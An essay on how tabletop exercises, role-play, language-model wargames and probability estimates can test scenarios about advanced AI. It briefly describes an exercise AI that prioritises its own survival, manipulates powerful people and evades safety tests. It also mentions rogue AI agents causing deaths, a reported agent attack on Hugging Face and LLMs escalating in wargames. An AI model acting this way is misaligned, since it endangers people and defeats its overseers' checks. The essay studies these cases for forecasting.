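A scenario writer working alone decides what the President orders, how China replies and whether the protesters go home. Because the writer already knows the ending, it is easy to have each character do whatever leads to it. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, depends on the heads of rival companies accepting a merger, and they do. In a role-play exercise, someone playing one of those executives might have refused in order to protect their company.

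A tabletop exercise is a structured role-play that gives these decisions to different people. Each person acts for a government, a company or another actor, without having to produce a coherent plot. The AI Futures Project values its exercises partly because participants follow the goals of their assigned roles, which makes them less likely to overlook a move that would obviously help them.

Trying to imagine the other side's point of view is a poor substitute for role-play. In *Role Thinking*, Green collected 101 forecasts of decisions in nine conflicts from naval postgraduate students who had first thought about how each party would see the situation. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than guesses.

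### One exercise from start to finish

Intelligence Rising began as a free-form role-play among researchers in Cambridge and Oxford, who turned it into a structured game in 2019. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe the rules, which work roughly as follows:

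1. The players split into four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams are the American and Chinese governments, and two are technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.
2. The game starts close to the present day. Each team has a budget and scores for military strength, hacking ability and influence. Global stability stands at 7 out of 10.
3. Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate with one another, then choose two policy actions of any kind. They also divide their research effort among projects on a chart of possible AI advances.
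4. A team can keep its policy actions or its research secret. It might sign a treaty against pushing AI further before safety research is complete, then carry on in private.
5. Once every team has committed itself, the facilitator, who acts as umpire, works out the results of all the moves together. Dice settle uncertain results, such as whether a cyberattack succeeds. Every second turn, the United States holds an election, which the dice decide after the facilitator has allowed for unemployment, unrest and foreign interference.
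6. A team that deploys the most advanced kind of AI in the game must roll to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one failure is enough for a bad ending.
7. Afterwards the facilitator talks with the players, and is supposed to fill in a form recording the main events and how prominent 11 themes were, including espionage and agreements.

A race with several winners is especially dangerous because each system gets a separate safety roll. If each had an 80 percent chance of being safe, three systems would all be safe only 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This assumes that the systems fail independently. If the companies used the same safety methods, their systems would be more likely to succeed or fail together.

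### What players did in 43 games

The three lead facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They then compared notes on three research questions: what policymakers need to know about AI's effects over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the games had changed their own views.

On the first question, they agreed that AI could destabilise society well before it reached its most advanced form, that a few companies and states held most of the power to steer it, and that cooperation was very hard. On the third, they had become much more worried about a war over AI. They had also become more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states.

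The recurring storylines are the most useful part for a scenario writer. Company teams usually raced each other, and told governments that safety mattered while often neglecting it. Government teams reacted late, and some were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to the most advanced AI. AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, near the end, which makes the AI-dominated election of 2028 in *AI 2040* look early.

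As the race neared its end, countries usually sided with their own companies. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's main chip factories, which slowed the Western companies but didn't stop them.

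Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it was complying. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity was cheating.

In 43 games, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. The games are far from a random sample of how real companies would behave; if they were one, this record would suggest that companies delay less than about 7 percent of the time. OpenAI did delay a model in August 2026 over its possible hacking ability, but it lost some time in a competition that continued, whereas the players faced the choice one move before their game ended. Some teams paused at an earlier stage, and those games tended to end better.

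### What the rules and the players put into the results

Some of these findings follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Unsurprisingly, government teams spent their time catching up. Players also found it easier to nationalise companies in China than in the United States, where a team that tried it had to pass an extra check representing opposition in Congress or the courts. Both rules are reasonable guesses about the world, but a writer can't cite the results as independent evidence for them.

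The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to show players that it might surprise them. Actual progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to the designers' expectations. The game was less accurate about companies, because it focused on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft while smaller firms, including OpenAI, produced many of the best systems.

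The players were unusual too. At least 39 of the 43 games included experts in AI or its governance, or people training to work in those fields, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. Of the games with a recorded location, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Players who acted as the Chinese government tended to make it careful and consistent about safety, which mostly shows how Western people interested in AI imagine Chinese leaders. The facilitators noticed that players could be confident in a role without playing it accurately, and that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

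The same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they had completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these limits and want other teams to run similar exercises. Until others do, the most informative results are those in which players acted against their own views. Many players cared about AI safety and still deployed the final system without waiting, so a lack of concern can't fully explain their decision. Wanting to win, or just to see how the game ended, may have been enough reason to deploy it.

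### What RAND's players recommended

RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a single government meeting rather than a whole race. Over two hours, 10 to 16 people play senior members of the National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. They learn of a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and agree on advice for the President. In a second round, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they have to reconsider their advice.

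*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. In the first round, participants learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims itself, since both the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement depended on such claims.

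The participants had the same reports but disagreed about what to do. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. A scenario writer who wants such a meeting to be believable should decide what the officials believe about AI before the crisis begins, because new intelligence reports may not lead them to agree.

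Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of an exercise about a different crisis. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, intelligence agencies confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. The mix of players varied widely between runs.

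| Run | Senior government officials, current or former | Government staff, current or former | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 places went to people with government experience, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. The third run mostly showed how junior analysts think officials behave.

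In all four runs, the advice depended on who the players thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to act before China could make any move around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could undermine the right response a week later.

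The players looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating datacentres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted backup communications, a faster way to analyse AI systems, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. Many thought the country was not adequately equipped to do any of this, and that responding might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they do in the second round.

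When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI identified itself as responsible five days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. In RAND's exercise, the players still needed a way to find out where the agents had come from after a week. A writer can therefore delay a government's reaction by leaving the culprit in doubt, without making any official slow or foolish.

RAND writes both rounds in advance, and nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI. This makes the exercise short enough for busy officials and easy to repeat with different groups. It also means no rival can respond to the advice given in the first round. The exercise is good evidence of what advisers might ask for, but it doesn't show whether a president would agree or what would happen next.

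### A cautious China in an AI Futures exercise

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises in which people played the other side. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took part in one based on the finished scenario. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he describes about a dozen players around a table, including an American president, a chief of staff and one person who represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*.

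Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which made it an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival above humanity's interests if the two conflicted. Adler points out that a human player can't think of the plans that a superintelligence would. An exercise may therefore make the AI too easy to beat, although a facilitator who declared its plans successful could make it too hard.

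The organisers can also change a country's character and play again. One participant played in a game much like Plan A, in which the humans won easily after a capable American government, very worried about AI, led an international pause. The AIs won easily in a later game, where China was the capable and worried power and would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance.

China failed because it had little to offer. The United States had more computing power and influence, and its government and leading company weren't worried enough about losing control to want a deal. Even in the earlier game, economic partners such as Brazil had refused to back a Chinese counterproposal to the American deal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

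The AIs advised powerful people and used those people's quarrels to gain influence. The American companies missed the problem because their safety tests checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. The participant wasn't sure that real AI systems would be so persuasive.

The two games suggest that a scenario in which China alone saves the world has to give China some way to make the United States stop. Because the games had different players and dice rolls, they can't establish that American caution matters more than Chinese caution.

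Another reader of this account objected that thousands or millions of AI copies, each with its own instructions, would have many different goals, so a few AI factions were not enough. The reply was that computing power is very unevenly distributed. The AIs in one company's datacentres had almost identical instructions and made up 20 percent of all AIs at the start and, at one point, just over half. The five largest groups had roughly 90 percent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. A writer can use the same reasoning to choose how many AI actors a story needs. If many companies had similar shares of the world's chips, the story would need more than a handful of AI factions.

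Such exercises can also include actors that most scenarios leave out. The *AGI Animals Wargame* first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged, then adapted it to include meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal campaigners, funders and the media.

### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

Nobody can yet compare these exercises with the real arrival of superintelligence, but role-play has been tested on smaller conflicts. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) compared three forecasting methods on six conflicts where the outcome was known but the participants didn't recognise it. Role-players were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and 28 percent for people using unaided judgement.

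Most of the role-players were students. Each read a description of one role and then of the conflict, met the others in character, and negotiated until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two people represented management, two represented the union and one was a mediator. The two sides had to accept the mediator's help if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. Of the 22 groups, 18 reached the same outcome as the real dispute.

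Other researchers suggested that game theory might be better suited to some types of conflict. In response, Green added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to study. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines these with the five earlier conflicts in which the parties had interacted. Green and Armstrong used the same eight conflicts to test structured analogies. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

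| Conflict | Guessing | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Sports players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telecoms company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's job grading | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
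| Iraq and Syria's dispute over a dam | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts, and pooling the results of the separate role-plays gave the right answer in seven. Game theorists did no better than students who simply made a judgement. Game theorists with more than five years' experience were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those with less. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and professionals how often each method would be right, the median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-play.

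A likely reason for the result is that role-players have to respond to what the other side does, including its stubbornness and anger, while a single forecaster has to imagine the whole exchange. When the New Zealand government split up an electricity company's main competitor in 1999, the company's executives role-played the managers of the new companies. The outcome contradicted their beliefs about the market so strongly that they ignored it. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

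For superintelligence scenarios, the most relevant row covers the only conflict between states, in which Iraq and Syria came close to war over the waters of the Euphrates in 1975. The samples are very small: nine of ten role-plays were right, compared with six of eight game theorists. If two more role-plays had been wrong, the game theorists would have done better. The eight conflicts together are good evidence for role-play in general, but this one adds little evidence about governments.

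### Why the result may not carry over to AI

Green's participants chose from a short list of decisions in a dispute that was already under way. A superintelligence exercise has no such list and covers months or years in which dozens of decisions affect one another. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* describes role-play as most effective when two parties in conflict respond to large changes. Superintelligence would be a large change, but it would involve many more than two parties.

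The umpire's role is a bigger difference. When Green's nurses and managers reached an agreement, that agreement was the forecast, and nobody had to rule on its effects. In an AI exercise, the facilitator or the rules determine how fast the technology improves, whether a theft succeeds and how the public reacts. If a government acts too late in a game where AI improves every 30 minutes, the delay may be due more to the timetable than to how governments behave. Organisers could test this by giving the same players the same crisis at half the speed.

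Most people who play AI exercises have chosen to spend an afternoon on the subject, and many work on it, whereas real cabinets include ministers who find it dull or far-fetched. Organisers can recruit more sceptics, but a sceptic who accepts the invitation will probably know more about AI than the average minister.

Role-play can be useful even though players don't face the consequences of their decisions. Green's students had nothing to lose, but they predicted the decisions of people with jobs, money and, in one case, a war at stake. The lack of real stakes may matter more for decisions with no close equivalent in a student's life, such as whether to bomb a datacentre in a country with nuclear weapons.

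Green also had between ten and 22 groups role-play each conflict, while most AI exercises run a given starting situation once or a few times. A single role-play in Green's studies was wrong 38 percent of the time on average. A writer can borrow moves that nobody had thought of from one game, but has to repeat the game with new players to learn which moves are typical.

### Language models as players

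Repeating a game with people is expensive, so some organisations have tried using language models. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built a system called Snow Globe and has developed games for it with the CIA. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) explains that models can play allies or enemies, advise human players, invent new events and judge the results of moves. They can also play a whole game by themselves many times. Players write their moves in ordinary language, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of options.

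In April 2025 six people used the system to work out a response to a fictional geopolitical crisis. Each had an AI assistant with one of six personalities, such as the Pacifist, which preferred the least aggressive option, and the Aggressor, which preferred the most aggressive. Three quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested an option they hadn't considered. This is encouraging, but it probably means three people out of four, since there were only six players and the average rating was 4.25 out of 5. The game tested how useful the assistants were, not whether the models behaved as real governments would.

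Brennan and colleagues found signs of bias in their tests. Mistral 7B, a small model, often favoured diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned personality should have made it aggressive. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did this less. In a crisis game, this bias could make peace look more likely than it is, and running the game 1,000 times would not correct the error. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found the opposite tendency in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). When five models played the governments of invented countries, all of them showed some escalation, which in rare cases included the use of nuclear weapons.

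All these models are now old, and newer ones may follow a role more faithfully. But a model that plays a general convincingly may still not choose what a general would. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO game about defending the Arctic, describes a test of whether an AI opponent could pursue consistent goals over several turns and behave in ways experts would find realistic. Passing such a test would show that the AI matched the experts' expectations, which could themselves be wrong. A better test would be to have models play Green's eight conflicts, after making sure the models didn't recognise the conflicts, and see whether their results were closer to 62 percent or 31 percent.

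A scenario writer can already run the same crisis with several AI models and several descriptions of each leader. If the ending changes with the model, the runs show how the models differ but give very little evidence of how the leaders would act.

### Is the world in equilibrium?

A writer can test a scenario without players or software. In its advice on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project suggests asking, "Is the world in equilibrium?" It is if every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. The writer stops the story at some date, lists what each actor could do next, and checks whether any of those moves would leave the actor better off. If one would, the writer should have the actor make that move or explain why it doesn't.

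The trailing American companies in *AI 2027* are a good test case. In July 2027 they can see that OpenBrain is winning, and they ask the government to slow it down. They could also combine their researchers and computing power, as two companies do in the AI Futures Project's later scenario. If a merger would help them, *AI 2027* needs a reason why they don't attempt one that summer, such as competition law or founders who refuse to work for each other.

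International agreements often fail the test, because writers can easily forget that countries that were racing before a deal will probably look for ways out of it. While working on the scenario that became *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to pause in the story before either had a superhuman coder. The team realised that a reliable pause would need ways of checking compliance that didn't exist yet. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop them, and also changed its real-world policy priorities.

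The test can rule out a story, but sometimes more than one story passes. In the earlier payoff table, when both countries expect a 40 percent chance of losing control, holding back together and racing together both pass. The writer still needs a history that explains how the two governments reached one outcome rather than the other.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's advice objected that the test "goes out the window with people like Trump". The reader cited tariffs and inconsistent export controls as policies that seemed to follow ego or whim more than national interest. The reader was also sure that American policy would change if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over AI, even though American interests would barely be affected.

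Green's results support part of this objection. Game theorists specialize in working out each party's best move, but their forecasts were no better than those of untrained students. A writer who assumes that every government will make its best move is therefore likely to get many decisions wrong.

The AI Futures Project accepts that actors can fail to serve their own interests through ignorance, poor coordination or not thinking of every option, and asks only that the writer give the reason. Writers can still use the test this way to find gaps in a plot, even if it is a poor way to predict what would fill them. A president's pride can be a good reason, but it should appear in the story before the plot depends on it.

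Players in a role-play can act out of pride and anger, but the result then depends on who plays the president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw players portray Republican presidents in very different ways, and took this variation as a sign of how uncertain a real president's behaviour would be. A scenario writer could give ten people playing the president the same crisis and the same insult, and count how many change course.

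## Attaching probabilities and checking them against events

If ten people play the same insulted president, a scenario writer can count their choices to estimate roughly how often a president would respond in each way. Most decisions in a scenario have no such count, so the writer has to estimate how likely each one is, combine the estimates, and later compare them with what happened.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

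In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then completely suspend relations that year. The second outcome requires the first, so it can't be more likely. But the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

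The invasion makes the suspension easier to imagine because it supplies a cause. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture steps leading to it, a habit Kahneman and Tversky named the simulation heuristic. A good scenario makes those steps very easy to picture. Someone who has read about the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* may find that sequence more likely than "the government gets involved somehow", although the second description covers that sequence and countless others. The same habit makes people underestimate the likelihood of futures that nobody has written up.

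Writing a story in order can also miss the likeliest story. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter compared this to a language model that always picks the likeliest next word, which doesn't produce the likeliest whole text. Suppose the United States has a 60 percent chance of racing and a 40 percent chance of making a deal. If a race can end in four equally likely ways, each race story has a 15 percent chance. If a deal leads to one particular ending 90 percent of the time, that story has a 36 percent chance. A writer who takes the likelier branch first will choose the race and end up with a story less than half as likely as that deal story.

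### Five steps at 70 percent

Suppose an agreement between the United States and China needs five things: voters who care about AI, an American president who wants a slowdown, Chinese leaders who want one too, companies that accept limits, and inspection equipment that is ready in time. If each has a 70 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

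They probably aren't independent, because a frightening event could make several of them likelier at once. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI seriously frightens people in both countries. If it does, each of the five has a 90 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 40 percent chance. Each still has an overall chance of 70 percent (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4), but the chance of all five is now much higher:

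0.6 × 0.9⁵ + 0.4 × 0.4⁵ = 0.354 + 0.004 ≈ 36%

Almost all of this probability comes from the case in which both countries are frightened. A writer could therefore learn more by studying what would frighten them both than by refining the estimate for any single step. Correlation can raise the result to at most 70 percent, which would happen if the five steps always occurred together. Negative correlation could lower it below 17 percent, for example if strict limits at home made a president feel safe enough to do without China.

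Writers can easily count the correlation twice. If a writer estimates the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have happened, the estimates already account for the correlation. In the example, those estimates would be 70, 79, 84, 87 and 89 percent, rising because each step is evidence that people are frightened, and multiplying them gives the same 36 percent. If the estimates are still 70 percent at every step under that assumption, the answer is 17 percent, however closely the steps are linked.

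### Choosing a useful condition

The last four of those estimates are conditional forecasts. A condition is worth including only if it is in doubt and would change the forecast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Their median probabilities rose to 20.5 and 18 percent when they assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. A condition about day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected AI to beat people at those by 2027. In a political scenario, "if Congress overrides a veto" is a stronger condition than "if Congress holds hearings on AI", which is weak for the same reason.

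A conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. Governments are more likely to slow AI down after something alarming has happened, so a forecaster might consider catastrophe more likely in worlds with a slowdown than in worlds without one, even while believing that slowdowns help. Someone choosing a policy needs to estimate what would happen with and without a slowdown from the same starting point.

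### The November 2026 forecast

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave median dates between May and November 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's report on Anthropic influenced the forecasters most. Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland, whose median had been about 2030. He also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that the benchmarks and other evidence showed.

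Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than these forecasts suggest.

The team's own dates have moved a long way in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines, reports in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was early 2032 in January 2026. In April, Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. By November, Lifland expected a superhuman researcher, a more advanced system, in 2027. These shifts affect the behaviour track because a system that arrives in 2027 will face Donald Trump and the Congress elected in November 2026, while one that arrives in 2032 will face a president who has not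 yet been elected.

The original forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), similarly assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large catastrophe and no serious disruption to supply chains. Its estimate therefore leaves out the question of whether anyone would choose to slow down, and quoting the date without these assumptions implies that no one will.

### Adding the chance of a slowdown

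To get an overall forecast, a writer averages the two cases, giving each the weight of its probability:

P(arrives by the end of 2027) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrives if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrives despite a slowdown)

A median between May and November 2027 implies a more than 50 percent chance that the event happens by the end of that year. Suppose that chance is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one.

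| Chance of a slowdown | Calculation | Chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 | 55% |
| 25% | 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 | 47.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 | 35% |

With these numbers, the overall median moves past the end of 2027 if the chance of a slowdown is above 20 percent. So two people who agree completely about the technology can forecast different years if they disagree about politics.

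The slowdown has to begin before the system exists. A treaty signed in 2029 wouldn't change any number in the table, so the relevant figure is the chance of serious limits within months.

The formula in the table also treats politics as unrelated to the speed of AI, although governments are more likely to act when AI is moving fast. Suppose 60 percent of possible worlds are on course for a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and a slowdown happens in 40 percent of those worlds but only 2.5 percent of the others. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 25 percent, but slowdowns now happen mostly in worlds where the researcher would otherwise arrive by then. The chance of arrival is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 38.5 percent instead of 47.5 percent.

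New legislation is the least promising route to a slowdown in time. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. If Trump vetoed a bill, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that would be pretty hard at today's level of concern, although 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. Companies could still agree to slow down, and the administration showed in June that it can restrict access to released models without Congress.

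In August 2026, Pethokoukis noted in *FP! Week In Review #43* that the expected dates for AGI on Metaculus and Kalshi kept getting later despite news of rapid progress, and suggested that traders might be allowing for a slowdown. The traders could also have doubted the news or disagreed about what counts as AGI. A forecasting site could separate the slowdown explanation from the other two by asking the question twice, once as usual and once on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

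### What forecasters expect governments to do

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. If such a deal needed five independent and equally likely steps, each would have a 55 to 72 percent chance. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. Multiplying the 5 to 20 percent by the remaining 85 percent gives about a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and the world avoids catastrophe.

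The team published the 5 to 20 percent estimate in the summer, when Kokotajlo expected full automation of AI research around the end of 2028. If the November medians are right, a superhuman AI researcher will exist more than a year before the fictional 2029 deal. The estimate should be reconsidered, because that timing could raise the chance of an agreement by frightening governments sooner, or lower it by leaving them no time to negotiate.

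Larger groups have forecast less ambitious actions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June. Sarma and colleagues like the panel's design because questioning the same people repeatedly may show who updates well on new evidence. At a forecasting workshop described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave six professional forecasters and five policy experts data on past technologies and asked whether a government-led project would build and acquire the first example of an advanced system they call AIR-10. The forecasts assume that someone in the United States develops it first, by 2035.

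| Outcome | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain or EU restricts a model's initial public release on safety grounds | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
| Government-led project builds the first AIR-10 | Anderson-Samways and Delaney, workshop average | 34% |
| The same, through a nationalised company | Anderson-Samways and Delaney, workshop average | 4% |
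| Plan A or something like it | AI Futures Project | 5–20% |

The workshop's professional forecasters averaged 28 percent and its policy experts 40 percent. The earlier count of technologies since 1880 also gave 28 percent, but the participants saw similar data before answering, so the two figures may not be independent. The participants' average 90 percent interval was wide, from 11 to 61 percent. They thought a government-led consortium (14 percent) was more than three times as likely as a nationalised company, so a writer who wants a government project in a scenario should probably give it several private partners.

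A survey share measures how many respondents expect an outcome, not how likely they think it is. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035, and only 5 percent anticipated that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up. If every expert had put the chance of that at 40 percent, none would have expected it to happen, and the share would have been zero.

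Conditional estimates can also help when a question is too hard to answer directly. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, expect Trump to negotiate directly with Xi Jinping if an AI incident kills many people, though they don't expect a treaty between the United States and China on the present course.

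The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 percent chance by 2031. If half of such events led to an emergency deal, this route would add about 8 percentage points. That is probably too high, because Jeremie Harris's example is a month-long power cut with two million deaths, far worse than the panel's threshold.

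### Scoring AI 2027's behavioural predictions

In February 2026, *AI 2027*'s lead authors graded its predictions about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65 percent figure covers mainly technology. For instance, the scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5 percent. The table uses Lifland and Kokotajlo's verdicts for 2025 but leaves out capability predictions like this one, because they don't measure how well the writers foresaw human behaviour.

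| Prediction | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025: few people use AI personal assistants, but many companies find ways to use agents | ChatGPT's agent struggled to gain users, while sales of Claude Code grew quickly | Right, by the authors' own grading |
| End of 2025: the leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly ahead, by the authors' own grading |
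| Mid-2026: China begins to nationalise AI research and sends over 80% of new chips to one site | More state oversight, but little public sign of centralisation on this scale | Probably wrong |
| Late 2026: the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with the leading company, slowed by bureaucracy | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and lost the government's business in February 2026, while OpenAI expanded its work | Right about demand, wrong about the obstacle |
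| Late 2026: 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Much of the opposition went into ballot measures, petitions and lawsuits | Open until the end of the year |
| 2026: the leader sells strong models, then withholds its best one in January 2027 | Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Right, but nine months early |
| End of 2026: the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion | OpenAI was at about $50 billion at the end of November | Close |
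| February 2027: AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's priority list | An executive order and a task force in 2026 | Not yet due |

The prediction about China was the boldest and has been the least accurate. In April 2026 FutureSearch found China noticeably absent from the parallels between the scenario and real events, and took this as a reason to expect China to play a smaller part later. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* described both governments as increasing their oversight in 2026 but treated full state control as an open question. The prediction is probably wrong, but public evidence can't rule out a secret programme.

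The scenario correctly predicted that the Pentagon would want the best models. It also predicted friction between a Pentagon that was slow to buy and a company that was willing to sell, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over what the military could do with the models and had little to do with procurement rules. The dispute then went to court, where a federal judge blocked the supply-chain designation, as FutureSearch reports.

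Officials became involved earlier than in the scenario, where the President first considers nationalisation in February 2027. By June 2026 senior officials had reportedly discussed buying stakes in major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and Sam Altman had raised the idea of OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also found an error in an assumption that affects many of their assumptions about behaviour. They had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but in early 2026 they estimated the real gap at zero to two months. Each company has less room to pause when the lead is narrower, so this error could make later predictions wrong, even those that have so far looked reasonable.

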